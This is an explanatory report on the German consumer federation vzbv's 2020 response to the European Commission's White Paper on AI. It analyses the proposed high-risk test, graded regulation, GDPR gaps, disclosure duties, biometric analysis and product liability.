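# The German consumer federation's 2020 response to the European Commission's White Paper on AI

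## What did the Commission propose in 2020, and who is vzbv?

The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband, or vzbv) is the umbrella body of Germany's consumer associations. In 2020 the European Commission, the EU's executive, which drafts its laws, set out how the EU might regulate artificial intelligence in its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). vzbv responded that year with a 20-page paper, also titled *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). vzbv welcomed regulation but argued that the Commission's test for "high-risk" AI would miss many systems that affect consumers. The Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021, and the EU adopted the final law in 2024.

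### The federation

vzbv came out of a merger of three federal consumer organisations in 2000. Its members are themselves organisations. In a brochure from the months after the filing, vzbv's *The Voice of Consumers* (2021), the federation counted 16 consumer associations, one in each German state, and 27 other member bodies. The state associations advise individual consumers, while vzbv lobbies, monitors markets and goes to court. Its current member list, vzbv's *Our members*, includes the tenants' union, the Association of Insured Persons, the charity Caritas, the digital-rights group Digitalcourage and Germany's informatics society. vzbv puts the total behind it at over 2,000 organisations and seven million individual members. Those people joined a tenants' union or a cycling federation, though, so the figure measures vzbv's reach more than any mandate on AI policy.

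Nearly all of vzbv's money is public. Its annual report, *Jahresbericht 2025*, lists income of €54.8 million for 2025. A federal grant supplied €25.3 million of that, and project funding, mostly from federal bodies, supplied another €29.0 million. Members paid €25,383 in fees, about 0.05% of the total. Around the time of the filing, vzbv's money also came from the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection, project funds and subscriptions. Its work includes criticising the German government, which provides most of its funding. Any bias this creates is unlikely to favour the companies that sell AI.

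The law also requires vzbv to be independent of companies in order to sue. According to *Das bundesrechtliche Verbandsklagerecht* (2025), an overview by the German parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages), consumer associations may bring collective actions if they are on an official list and take no more than 5 per cent of their funds from businesses. They can seek an injunction, which makes a company stop an unlawful practice or drop an unlawful contract term. They can also bring a model declaratory action, in which a court settles the legal and factual questions that many consumers' claims have in common. Germany introduced that action in 2018, and consumers still have to claim their money themselves after a successful one. A 2023 law added the redress action, with which an association can obtain payment for consumers directly. In a comment on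 the draft, vzbv stressed how far the law was meant to go beyond the 2018 model. When it filed its response in 2020, vzbv could therefore sue to stop a practice or to settle questions common to many claims, but it could not collect compensation for a whole group.

vzbv uses these powers to start between 200 and 300 actions a year, by cease-and-desist letter or in court, according to *Verbraucherzentrale Bundesverband*, a profile by BEUC, the European umbrella group it helped to found. By June 2025, more than 100,000 people had joined vzbv's collective action against Vodafone over a price rise. Its standing to sue over data protection breaches was long uncertain, until Germany's Federal Court of Justice confirmed in March 2025, in a case against Meta, that consumer associations may do so. This caseload gives vzbv a practical interest in what companies must record and disclose, and in who has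 to prove what, and much of its response to the White Paper is about these questions.

### What the White Paper was

The Commission uses White Papers, which are not legally binding, to set out policy options and collect reactions before it drafts a law. In the first part of its White Paper on AI, dated 19 February 2020, the Commission covered investment, research and skills, aiming to attract over €20 billion a year to AI in the EU over the following decade. In the other part, which vzbv focused on, it outlined future rules.

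The European Commission thought existing law on data protection, discrimination, consumer rights and product safety already applied to AI, but worried that it would be hard to enforce. When nobody outside a company can see how a system reached a decision, the person affected struggles to show that the decision broke the law. The Commission also saw gaps in the law, such as EU product safety rules that didn't cover services and that focused on risks present when a product first went on sale, although software can change afterwards. It also feared that member states would each write their own AI rules and split the single market. It concluded that the EU might need a new law specifically on AI, as well as changes to existing laws.

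### The two-condition test

The Commission wanted to avoid burdening every user of AI, especially small firms, so it proposed limiting the new duties to "high-risk" applications. An application would count as high-risk only if it met two conditions.

An application meets the first part of the test if it is used in a sector where significant risks can be expected, given the activities typical of that sector. The future law would contain an exhaustive list of these sectors, which the EU would review periodically. As examples, the Commission named healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. For the public sector, it suggested asylum, migration, border control, the judiciary, social security and employment services.

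Within a listed sector, an application counts as high-risk only if the way people use it is also likely to create significant risks. The Commission's example is a hospital's appointment scheduling system. Healthcare could well be on the list, but a flaw in scheduling will not normally do enough harm to justify legislation, so the system stays outside the new rules. The Commission suggested judging a use by whether it has legal or similarly significant effects on the rights of people or companies, poses a risk of death, injury or significant damage, or has effects that they cannot reasonably avoid.

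The Commission proposed to skip the test for some uses and always treat them as high-risk, whatever the sector. These included AI used in recruitment or in situations affecting workers' rights, as well as remote biometric identification and other intrusive surveillance. Remote biometric identification means establishing who many people are, at a distance and continuously in a public space, by checking their faces or other bodily features against a database. The exception to the test does not cover authentication, such as unlocking a phone with one's face. The Commission was much vaguer about consumers, writing only that further applications affecting consumer rights "could be considered".

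An application is high-risk if its sector is on the list and its use is risky, or if it belongs to one of the exceptions. A seriously harmful application in an unlisted sector is therefore not classed as high-risk unless an exception covers it. vzbv's main objection starts from this gap.

### Duties for high-risk uses, a label for the rest

For high-risk applications the European Commission had six groups of requirements in mind:

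- **Training data** broad enough to cover dangerous situations and representative enough to avoid unlawful discrimination, with protection for personal data.
- **Records** of the data and of how developers built and tested the system, and in "certain justified cases" the datasets themselves.
- **Information** about what the system can do, its limits and its expected accuracy, chiefly for the businesses deploying it. Citizens would also have to learn that they were dealing with a machine, unless that was obvious.
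- **Robustness and accuracy**, including reproducible results and resistance to attack.
- **Human oversight**, in a form that depends on the use.
- **Special rules for remote biometric identification**, on which the Commission promised a separate public debate.

In one of the White Paper's examples of human oversight, only a human may reject an application for social security benefits. In another, an AI system may reject a credit card application, but a human must be able to review the rejection afterwards. Consumer credit is not among the White Paper's sample sectors, and the Commission did not explain whether it expected to add finance to the list or had consumer credit in mind as an exception.

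A high-risk system would have to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the legal requirements, before it went on the market. The assessment could involve testing, inspection or certification, and might have to be repeated for systems that keep learning. Independent bodies chosen by the member states could carry it out. The duties would fall on whichever party, developer or deployer, could best deal with the risk, and would apply to any company serving the EU market, including foreign ones.

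AI applications that were not high-risk would face no new mandatory duties, though existing law would still apply to them. Their providers could volunteer for a quality label, whose requirements would then be binding.

The Commission proposed a two-condition test to determine which applications the new law would cover, and a binary classification under which an application would be subject to either all the new duties or none. A legislator could change one feature and keep the other, for instance by dropping the sector condition while still sorting every application into two classes. vzbv objected to both features, for different reasons.

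### The German alternative: five levels

vzbv turned to Germany's Data Ethics Commission for an alternative to the two classes. This expert body, which the German government set up in July 2018, delivered its opinion on 23 October 2019. It proposed five levels of regulation for "algorithmic systems", a wider term than AI. The levels are based on a system's potential for harm, and levels 2 to 4 each add measures to those of the levels below.

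| Level | Potential for harm | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None or negligible | No special measures |
| 2 | Some | Measures such as transparency duties, a published risk assessment, and controls or audits after the fact |
| 3 | Regular or significant | Additional measures such as approval before use |
| 4 | Serious | Additional measures such as continuous oversight by the authorities through a live interface |
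| 5 | Untenable | A partial or complete ban |

The White Paper has nothing that corresponds to level 2 of this scale, where light duties apply to systems that pose some risk but not a high one. The European Commission described the German scheme in one sentence, as running from no regulation to a complete ban. It cited the scheme, along with a Danish data ethics seal and a Maltese certification system, as a sign that national approaches were diverging, and did not discuss it as a model for the EU.

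vzbv was not a neutral reader of the opinion. It had sat on the Data Ethics Commission itself, as vzbv (2020) noted in a check on how far the German government had carried out the recommendations after six months. It had also drawn up a two-page list of tasks for the government, vzbv's *Handlungsempfehlungen der Datenethikkommission* (2020), and it returned to the subject after a year in vzbv's *Evaluierung* (2020). When the filing cites the Data Ethics Commission in support of vzbv's position, then, part of that support comes from a text that vzbv helped to write.

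The filing's other main authority, the German legal scholar Mario Martini, has even closer ties to vzbv, since he wrote his 2019 expert opinion on the fundamentals of a regulatory system for algorithm-based processes on its behalf. vzbv cites his view that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, leaves gaps because it does not regulate profiling or scoring as such, or the automated preparation of decisions that a human then makes. It also cites him for the position that the law should grade its requirements by risk. The agreement between vzbv, Martini and the Data Ethics Commission is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected parties would be, though these ties don't make the arguments wrong.

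### The consultation and the filing

The Commission first asked for comments by 19 May 2020, but later extended the deadline. The consultation ran from 19 February to 14 June, according to its results page, which has the same title as the policy paper, *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (European Commission, 2020). It centred on an online questionnaire about investment, the future rules, and safety and liability. Wahl (2020) reported in *Commission*, a news item for the legal journal eucrim, that the consultation drew more than 1,250 contributions from around the world. In the preliminary count, 42.5 per cent of respondents wanted to limit new rules to high-risk applications and 30.6 per cent were sceptical of doing so. Many respondents, though not a majority, therefore shared vzbv's doubts about the scope. Because respondents chose to take part, the percentages are weak evidence of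 European public opinion.

The Commission's final report and the full feedback can be downloaded from the results page. According to Wahl, the report links to all contributions and position papers. It is unconfirmed whether that archive contains the filing, a questionnaire completed by vzbv, or both.

The dates on the filing do not show how or when vzbv submitted it. The cover is dated 11 May 2020, eight days before the original deadline. The file name suggests 11 June, three days before the extended deadline, and the web folder suggests 18 June, after the consultation had closed. The text cites a Vox article whose web address is dated 11 May, so vzbv cannot have finished the paper before the date on the cover. vzbv may have written it for the first deadline, used the extension, and put it online afterwards. This would fit all three dates, but it is a guess. The cover calls the document "Proposals"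 and names no consultation, whereas vzbv's next paper for Brussels, *A European Legal Act laying down Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), dated 8 September, names the consultation on its cover.

After a summary and an introduction, vzbv arranges its comments under eight numbered headings:

1. how AI rules should complement the GDPR
2. the scope of the framework
3. transparency for consumers
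4. the keeping of records and data
5. remote biometric analysis
6. governance
7. international trade
8. liability

Scope takes up about eight of the 20 pages and liability about three, while trade gets a few sentences. The document looks unfinished in places. A word-processor error message appears in place of the running title, and the summary lists the Commission's example sectors as healthcare, transport, police and judiciary, which omits energy and adds the police, whom the Commission had not named. The list in the body is correct.

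## Why did vzbv think the high-risk test would fail consumers?

vzbv agreed with the Commission that the duties on an AI system should depend on its risk. It disagreed about how to find the risky systems. vzbv objected that the two-condition test would miss dangerous uses outside the listed sectors, that two classes were too coarse, that the criteria for risk overlooked harm to groups and to society, that they did not name economic loss, and that the White Paper left unclear what counted as AI. Most of its examples come from insurance and online platforms, neither of which was among the Commission's sample sectors.

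### A car insurance tariff under the two-condition test

vzbv named behaviour-based car insurance, also called telematic insurance, as a high-risk use that the White Paper's test would miss, though it did not apply the test to such a tariff step by step. In this kind of insurance, the insurer monitors how each customer drives and uses the data to set the premium. Sometimes software makes the decision alone, and sometimes an employee formally decides but relies on a profile prepared by the software.

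The test starts with the sector, and insurance is not one of the Commission's four examples. A regulator could perhaps interpret transport, which is one of them, broadly enough to include car insurance. But the White Paper's criterion concerns the activities typical of a sector, and insurers price risks and pay claims rather than carry passengers. Going by the Commission's examples, the tariff fails the first condition however the insurer uses the data.

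If the EU had put insurance on the list, whether the tariff met the second condition would have depended on its design. A refusal of cover might compare to a legal effect, because drivers need liability insurance by law, but a slightly higher premium hardly would. The Commission also asked whether people could reasonably avoid the effect, and drivers can avoid telematics as long as insurers still sell ordinary tariffs. However, vzbv cited a survey by a German government advisory council in which some insurers called the trend towards behavioural tariffs irreversible. If they are right, telematics will become harder to avoid.

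The tariff could then count as high-risk only under the exceptions. The Commission wanted to include "intrusive surveillance technologies" in any sector, and a device that records every trip might qualify, but the Commission did not define the term and vzbv did not make this argument. The Commission also mentioned consumer rights, but too vaguely to commit itself to anything. The insurer would therefore most likely have no new duties.

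The Commission's four sectors were only examples, but vzbv argued as though they were the final list, and it got them wrong in its summary. The insurance examples show that a list of these four sectors would be too short, but not that every list would fail.

BEUC (2020) asked more generally why decisions in different sectors should be assessed differently if they rest on the same parameters and techniques and the harm comes from a biased algorithm. In a later study for the Commission, *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) surveyed the risks to fundamental rights and similarly concluded that they depend heavily on the context and the specific use. The sector is part of the context, so a list of sectors could still be useful, but it is a poor substitute for assessing the specific use.

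### The same tariff under graded rules

vzbv wanted horizontal rules with a single set of criteria for all sectors, to which the EU could add sector-specific rules later. Under such rules nobody has to decide whether insurance is a risky sector. The regulator asks how much harm the tariff could do, and the answer determines the duties. vzbv borrowed the Data Ethics Commission's five levels for this purpose but did not place telematics on them. A tariff that only gives careful drivers a small discount might belong on level 2, so the insurer would have to publish a risk assessment and accept audits. If the system could double a premium or refuse cover, it might belong on level 3, and the insurer could need approval before using it. The insurer would have some new duties in both cases.

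The same goes for automated insurance claims. According to vzbv, some private health insurers let software check whether a contract covers a treatment, and the company Tractable estimates repair costs from photos of damaged cars within 30 seconds. An Allianz app in Austria also decides claims, usually with a human involved. A wrongly rejected hospital bill could cost a customer far more than a telematics surcharge. Under the two-condition test, a regulator would first have to decide whether a private health insurer belongs to healthcare or to insurance.

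### Small losses for many people

The White Paper's criteria for a high-risk use mention effects on individuals and companies. vzbv pointed out that this is inconsistent with the introduction, where the Commission wrote that AI's impact on society as a whole should also count. vzbv's main example is price discrimination against single parents. If an online shop's software charged 100,000 single parents €20 a year more than other customers, none of them would lose enough to make the use high-risk, but together they would lose €2 million. Anti-discrimination law might not help them, because it does not protect every group that software can single out. vzbv raised a similar worry about targeted advertising, which could prevent people on low incomes from seeing adverts for better jobs and homes, and cited the US housing department's 2019 charge against Facebook over housing adverts.

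vzbv did not explain which group losses should count, however. A student discount also makes some groups pay more than others. To treat it differently from a surcharge on single parents, a regulator would need a further criterion, such as whether the group is already at a disadvantage, and vzbv only recommended that the assessment include the impact on "specific social groups".

vzbv also wanted the law to name economic loss. The Commission had already included "significant material or immaterial damage", and vzbv conceded in its summary that material damage implicitly covers economic loss. Two other responses show why explicit wording could matter. BEUC pointed out that the Commission had explained material harm as harm to people's health and safety and damage to property, which leaves out an inflated premium. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a trade association for digital technology companies, thought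 that economic loss could fall under *immaterial* damage, a term it wanted to delete as too vague. On that reading, the deletion could have taken economic loss out of the law. Naming economic loss would have removed the doubt, but it would not have helped the single parents, because €20 is not significant for any one of them unless the regulator adds up the losses across the group.

vzbv also wanted lost access to markets to count as harm, and here it used Airbnb. The company holds a patent on software that would scan a guest's online traces and score the person's trustworthiness. The criteria include alleged drinking habits, alleged involvement in pornography, "online content with negative language", social connections, and records of work and education. vzbv imagined a restaurant owner whom the software takes for an alcoholic because she advertises wine, and a journalist whose research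 into forced sex work looks like involvement in pornography. These are plausible mistakes, but vzbv invented them, and it admitted that nobody outside knew how far Airbnb used the software. The example shows what the two-condition test could let through. It is not evidence that anyone had lost a booking this way.

### What counts as AI

vzbv found two definitions in the White Paper and disliked both. The Commission first described AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power, which could apply to any software. It then cited the definition of its High-Level Expert Group on AI, an advisory body, under which AI systems "can also adapt their behaviour" by analysing the effects of their earlier actions. vzbv feared that this would exclude systems that do not adapt, and that companies would escape the law by arguing that their product was not AI. A telematics tariff that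 deducts points for hard braking by a fixed formula never adapts, yet it can overcharge a driver as easily as a learning system can.

This reading of the expert group's definition is strained, because the group wrote that AI systems "can" adapt, not that they must, and explicitly included systems that use symbolic rules. BEUC also treated adaptation as something an AI system should be capable of, but it recommended the definition that vzbv thought too narrow.

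vzbv's alternative was algorithm-based decision-making (ADM), the whole process from collecting data to deriving a decision or a recommendation from them. ADM suits insurance well. It covers fixed formulas and learning systems alike, and it includes cases where an employee has the last word. BEUC favoured the term too, in passages nearly identical to vzbv's, but suggested "robotics" or "algorithmic systems" for other contexts, so ADM may be an awkward fit for physical machines. It is also very broad. A spreadsheet that ranks customers by their past orders could qualify, and a law with this scope would be unworkable if every system in it had heavy duties. vzbv's preference for ADM therefore depends on its demand for graded duties.

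### Is the sector list redundant?

vzbv had one argument against sector lists of any length. It counted three sets of criteria in the White Paper's scheme: one to find risky sectors, one to find risky uses within them, and one to find risky uses everywhere else. Criteria for risky uses everywhere else cannot depend on the sector, so they would work inside the listed sectors too. vzbv concluded that the EU needed only this set and could drop the others.

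The White Paper's rule has this form:

high-risk = (listed sector AND risky use) OR exception

If the exceptions cover every use risky enough to meet the second condition, the sector list makes no difference and vzbv is right. But lawmakers could set a higher bar for the exceptions. A moderately risky use would then be high-risk in a hospital but not in an online shop, because only the hospital is in a listed sector. The Commission wrote of "exceptional instances", which suggests that it had a higher bar in mind.

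The White Paper also gave examples of exceptions without stating general criteria for them. If the law simply lists the exceptions, companies and regulators don't need such criteria, since a company can tell whether its software screens job applicants. Lawmakers still need reasons for what they put on the list. The Commission justified the exception for recruitment by its importance to individuals and by EU law on equality at work, and a consumer association could make a similar case for housing or insurance. vzbv's argument therefore supports a demand for consistency in choosing the exceptions, which is less than vzbv claimed.

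A sector list can also save work. An online shop outside the listed sectors would know at once that it had no new duties unless an exception applied. Under vzbv's horizontal rules, it would have to assess its systems, even if only to show that they were harmless. The Commission chose a narrow scope partly for this reason. The list saves less work if the exceptions are numerous or unclear, and critics with quite different aims thought the exceptions were a problem. EPICENTER, a network of think tanks, wrote in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that exceptions that apply in any sector arguably undermine legal certainty. DIGITALEUROPE did not want them to be open-ended. The German federal government argued that if the Commission needed exceptions, it should rethink its definition of high risk and perhaps widen it.

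vzbv promised that a single set of criteria would give companies more certainty, but it did not draft the criteria. BEUC called the Commission's definition tautological, because it explains high risk by "significant risks". The wording that BEUC preferred, from the Data Ethics Commission, is "regular or significant potential for harm", and it is hardly more precise. A company can look up its sector on a list more easily than it can apply a standard like that.

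### Are two classes too few?

vzbv's objection to the binary classification would stand even without a sector list. Under a binary rule, vzbv argued, systems that could do moderate harm face the same requirements as systems that could do very serious harm, so the rule must be too harsh on some and too lenient on others. To avoid burdening the moderate cases too heavily, lawmakers have to set the threshold high, and consumers get no new protection from anything below it.

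"Must" is too strong, because systems in one class can have different duties. The Commission already planned to vary human oversight by use and to add special rules for remote biometric identification. DIGITALEUROPE wanted duties that fit the actual risk of each high-risk system. Adding more risk levels doesn't entirely remove the problem either, since systems on the same level still differ.

vzbv is on firmer ground below the threshold, where the Commission offered only existing law and a voluntary label. The Bundesregierung found this hard to reconcile with the Commission's own view that existing law did not cover certain aspects of AI. The Scottish Government's *European Commission white paper on artificial intelligence* challenged the White Paper's example of a harmless system, hospital appointment scheduling. If the software gave a patient the wrong priority, it could delay life-saving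 treatment. A list of excepted purposes would not catch this case either. The Scottish Government described risk as a continuum and wanted the level of risk to determine how strictly each system had to meet the requirements.

Five levels have four boundaries, compared with one between two classes, so companies and regulators would have more to argue about. Most of these arguments would matter less, because crossing a boundary would add only some duties instead of all of them. The exceptions are the step to level 3, where a company may need approval before use, and the step to level 5, where it may face a ban. Removing the sector condition would also end arguments about whether health insurance is healthcare. There was little experience to show which effect would be larger. Renda and colleagues reported that Canada had graded rules for automated decisions, but that no country had attempted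 a comprehensive framework for AI across sectors.

The Scottish Government warned that finer assessment requires judgement and perhaps a dialogue between developer and regulator, which takes time for both and could burden small firms. vzbv did not discuss these drawbacks. It wrote that grading would reduce the regulatory burden, which can be true for systems that would otherwise face all the high-risk duties. But the burden would increase for the many systems that would have faced no new duties under the White Paper.

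### How other respondents answered

Wahl reported that 42.5 per cent of respondents favoured limiting new rules to high-risk applications and 30.6 per cent were sceptical, which leaves 26.9 per cent in neither group. The questionnaire described high-risk applications as those whose possible harm is "particularly high" and did not mention sectors in that question, so a respondent could accept the binary classification and still agree with vzbv that the sector condition was wrong. Support for new rules of some kind was broad. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission publishes findings from public consultation on AI*, 42 per cent asked for a new framework, 33 per cent wanted changes to existing law, and only 3 per cent thought current law was sufficient.

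vzbv wrote that business and academics "in general" wanted a more graded approach. For business this was an overstatement. bevh's *Position on the EU's AI White Paper* (2020), from Germany's association of online retailers, broadly backs the two-condition test and rejects the Data Ethics Commission's scheme as putting algorithms under "general suspicion". bevh gave the automated sorting of product lists as an example of a harmless use. The scheme has no special measures for harmless systems either, so part of this complaint misses its target, although a retailer would still have to work out which level it was on.

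The German Banking Industry Committee's position was closer to vzbv's. In its *Consultation on the European White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a questionnaire it completed on behalf of about 1,700 banks, the committee asked for higher requirements for high-risk AI and minimum standards for low-risk AI.

| Respondent | Sector condition | AI below high risk |
|---|---|---|
| vzbv | Drop it | Duties that rise with the risk |
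| BEUC | Drop it | Basic duties for all AI, rising with the risk |
| Bundesregierung | Rethink it and perhaps widen the definition | More than two classes, with no special controls on harmless uses |
| German Banking Industry Committee | No stated view | Minimum standards |
| DIGITALEUROPE | Keep it, but give the use more weight | Existing law, possibly with a voluntary label |
| bevh | Keep it | No new mandatory duties |

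BEUC's support adds little, since vzbv is a member and the two responses share text. The banks' answer is stronger evidence. Banking was not among the Commission's sample sectors, so most of their systems might have escaped the new duties, but they asked for minimum standards anyway. They gave no reason, though they may have hoped that such standards would also bind less regulated competitors.

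## What protections did vzbv ask for?

Besides a wider scope, vzbv wanted consumers to have stronger rights against the companies that develop and use AI. It asked for rules on profiling, two kinds of disclosure, limits on biometric analysis and easier compensation for damage. In each case it argued that existing EU law left a gap. Court rulings and a new directive have since narrowed several of these gaps.

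### Gaps in data protection law

The European Commission's White Paper referred several times to the GDPR as protection that consumers already had. vzbv disagreed, pointing to three gaps in the GDPR. Martini had already named two, one on profiling and scoring (the use of data to evaluate people or predict their behaviour) and one on software that merely prepares a human decision. The third was that the GDPR covers only personal data, although companies increasingly use other data in decisions about consumers.

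The complaints about profiling and prepared decisions come from the wording of Article 22, which gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. But if an employee signs off on the software's recommendation, the company can argue that the decision was not solely automated and that Article 22 does not apply.

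vzbv wanted the EU to set red lines for profiling and to require recognised statistical methods and demonstrably relevant data. Section 31 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act already had almost the same quality rule for scores that companies use in decisions about contracts. vzbv was in effect asking the EU to adopt a German rule and extend it beyond scoring. Its claim that the GDPR does not regulate profiling as such is a little too strong, though. Profiling with personal data needs a legal basis like any other processing, and the GDPR's general principles, such as accuracy, apply to it. The GDPR lacked detailed rules made for profiling.

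A dispute about prepared decisions was already under way when vzbv wrote its response. A lender had refused a loan to a woman, known in the case as OQ, after receiving negative information about her from the German credit agency SCHUFA. When she asked SCHUFA for her data, it told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. Hesse's data protection commissioner rejected her complaint on 3 June 2020, while the White Paper consultation was still open.

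In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union decided the point in her favour, holding that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low. The judges reasoned that, under a narrower reading, applicants could not find out how their score was calculated, because the agency would have no duty to explain it and the lender generally would not know. According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the first time the Court had interpreted Article 22. vzbv's reading was therefore defensible in 2020, although the GDPR turned out to protect consumers better than vzbv thought.

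The ruling does not help an applicant whose lender gives the score little weight. It is also unclear how far the ruling applies to the telematic tariffs that worried vzbv, where one insurer both prepares the profile and makes the decision. Part of the Court's reasoning depended on there being three parties, with one company holding the knowledge and another making the decision.

The judges did not deal with non-personal data, but this gap is probably smaller than vzbv suggested. If an insurer uses a district's accident statistics to calculate a risk score for a named customer, the score is personal data even though the statistics are not. The GDPR therefore applies to the score.

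### A public risk assessment and a personal explanation

The White Paper's only firm disclosure duty towards consumers was to tell them they were dealing with a machine. vzbv wanted to add two more, both concerning how a system works.

vzbv wanted companies operating AI to be required to publish a **risk assessment**, excluding business secrets. The assessment would describe the training data in general terms, the categories of data behind each decision, what the system optimises for, how accurate it is and what the developers did about bias. It would also cover risks to self-determination, privacy, physical and personal integrity and property, and the risk of discrimination, even where the system used no personal data. vzbv hoped this would allow an informed public debate.

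vzbv also asked that people affected by a high-risk system receive an **individual explanation** of their result. It argued that without one, they could not contest a mistaken or discriminatory decision on good grounds.

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and a health insurer rejects a bill. With invented details, the consumer might learn the following:

| Case | From the published risk assessment | From the individual explanation |
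|---|---|---|
| Refused loan | The software uses income, debts and payment history, and wrongly turns down 6 per cent of reliable borrowers | Two unpaid phone bills caused the refusal, and without them the bank would have approved the loan |
| Rejected medical bill | The software compares invoices with the contract and misreads 2 per cent of them | The software took the treatment for cosmetic surgery, which the contract excludes |

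The loan applicant can use the explanation to check whether the phone bills were really hers, but not whether the bank turns down reliable single parents more often than other reliable borrowers. For that she would need error rates for different groups, which belong in the published assessment. vzbv is therefore right to ask for both documents.

vzbv wanted the published assessment to include the "logic of the model". The weakness of this proposal is that a company may regard that logic as a business secret, as SCHUFA did with its weights, and vzbv did not say who would settle such a dispute. It was also unclear about who would have to give the individual explanation, since it named operators in its argument but providers in its recommendation. For a loan, the operator could be the bank and the provider a credit agency, and OQ's case shows that the bank may be unable to explain the score.

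The Court of Justice of the European Union has since dealt with both problems for automated decisions under the GDPR. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet to refuse a woman called CK a contract costing €10 a month. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

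The judges held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough. They suggested that a company could tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to a data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

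vzbv had assumed that the GDPR required only a general account of how a system works. For automated decisions under Article 22, the ruling gives consumers most of the "comprehensible, relevant and concrete" explanation that vzbv wanted. vzbv's own proposal was broader, because it would have applied to every high-risk system, including those where an employee makes the final decision. But CK's case also shows how little a right may be worth without enforcement. An Austrian court had found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had breached its duty to inform her or to justify its silence. More than five years later, she was still trying to have that decision enforced.

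### Faces, moods and traces of sweat

The White Paper's special rules on biometrics covered remote identification. vzbv wanted the law to cover remote biometric analysis in general, including software that infers moods or personality from speech and facial expressions, and lie detectors that track eye movements and pupil size. A supermarket, for example, could analyse customers on video and adjust its offers to them in real time. vzbv feared that such analysis would let businesses know far more about consumers than consumers knew about businesses.

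vzbv argued that the GDPR was insufficient here because of its gaps on profiling and prepared decisions. It could have made a more direct argument. The GDPR's special protection for biometric data applies to data used "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person". A camera that reads a shopper's mood without establishing who she is may therefore fall outside it.

vzbv also wanted strict limits on the analysis of "metabolites", by which it meant traces that people leave behind or give off, such as sweat, dust and breath. These could reveal habits and consumption. Its evidence was one article in *The Economist* from February 2020, and it did not name any company that analysed consumers in this way. Here it was asking for regulation before a market existed.

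vzbv proposed to prohibit remote biometric identification in public places, supermarkets among them, until there was adequate research on its dangers and its effects on people and society. The ban would bind public and private operators alike, and the same would apply to metabolite analysis. vzbv did not say who would judge when the research was adequate, so a temporary ban could last indefinitely.

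The proposed ban, as worded, does not include mood analysis, though this would face the "strictest regulatory requirements". A supermarket could not use cameras to recognise a returning customer, but it could perhaps still use them to judge whether she was in the mood to spend. Wahl's *EDPS Opinion on AI White Paper* reports that in June 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, backed a moratorium on automated recognition of human features in public spaces, not only faces.

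### Datasets, technical help and trade

vzbv objected that the White Paper gave no criteria for when companies would have to keep the datasets themselves as well as records of them. Under graded rules, the law could set a risk level above which companies had to retain the data for inspection. vzbv didn't propose a level, and it did not discuss the conflict with the GDPR, which limits how long companies may keep data that identify people. An inspector looking for bias may need the very data that a company should otherwise delete.

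vzbv wanted a European body, possibly an agency, to help national authorities examine AI systems. It would support the authorities already responsible for each sector, which know their industries but may have no data scientists. The Data Ethics Commission had recommended national competence centres for Germany. vzbv applied the idea to the EU, arguing that smaller member states would struggle to build the expertise alone.

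vzbv also warned the Commission not to accept trade commitments that would restrict future AI rules, and mentioned the e-commerce negotiations at the World Trade Organization. It did not identify any clause that would cause a problem.

### Compensation for damage

vzbv's most detailed demands concerned the Product Liability Directive of 1985. Under this directive a manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product even if it was not at fault. The consumer must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them.

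vzbv thought this was too hard with AI. Suppose that a smart heating system switches itself off in winter and the pipes burst. The thermostat, the control hub and the weather service come from three companies. Each can blame the others, and only they have the data that would show what went wrong. The software may also have changed since the family bought it, through updates or machine learning, whereas the 1985 rules assume that the manufacturer has no influence over a product after the sale.

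In 2024, the EU replaced the old rules with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, accepting much of vzbv's diagnosis but only some of its remedies.

| vzbv's demand | The 2024 directive |
|---|---|
| Treat software and digital content as products | Software is a product, including when it runs in the cloud, but media files and e-books are not |
| Make developers and deployers liable without a defect | The product must still be defective |
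| Put the burden of proof on the companies | The consumer keeps it, with help from disclosure and presumptions |
| Make everyone involved in a connected system jointly liable | Companies share liability only if each is liable under the directive |
| Cover damaged and leaked data, and consider financial losses | Destroyed or corrupted private data count, but leaks and purely financial losses do not |

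vzbv's most radical demand was to drop the defect. Developers and deployers would pay whenever a product caused damage "while used as intended". This would spare the family an argument about what was wrong with the heating, but it could also penalise products that make people safer. If an AI system missed one tumour in 200 where doctors missed one in 50, its developer might have to pay for every tumour it missed. vzbv did not discuss this cost or who would bear it.

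The 2024 directive still requires a defect for liability but adapts the definition to software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect, and courts must consider the product's ability to learn and its interaction with other products. The manufacturer remains liable for defects that software under its control causes after the sale. This addresses vzbv's complaint about updates without making companies liable for products that are as safe as they should be.

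The European Union wrote in the directive's recitals that it wanted to avoid reversing the burden of proof. Instead, a consumer with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the company to disclose evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety rules, for example by not logging information as the law requires. vzbv had also wanted missing logs to count against the company, even if no separate rule required logging.

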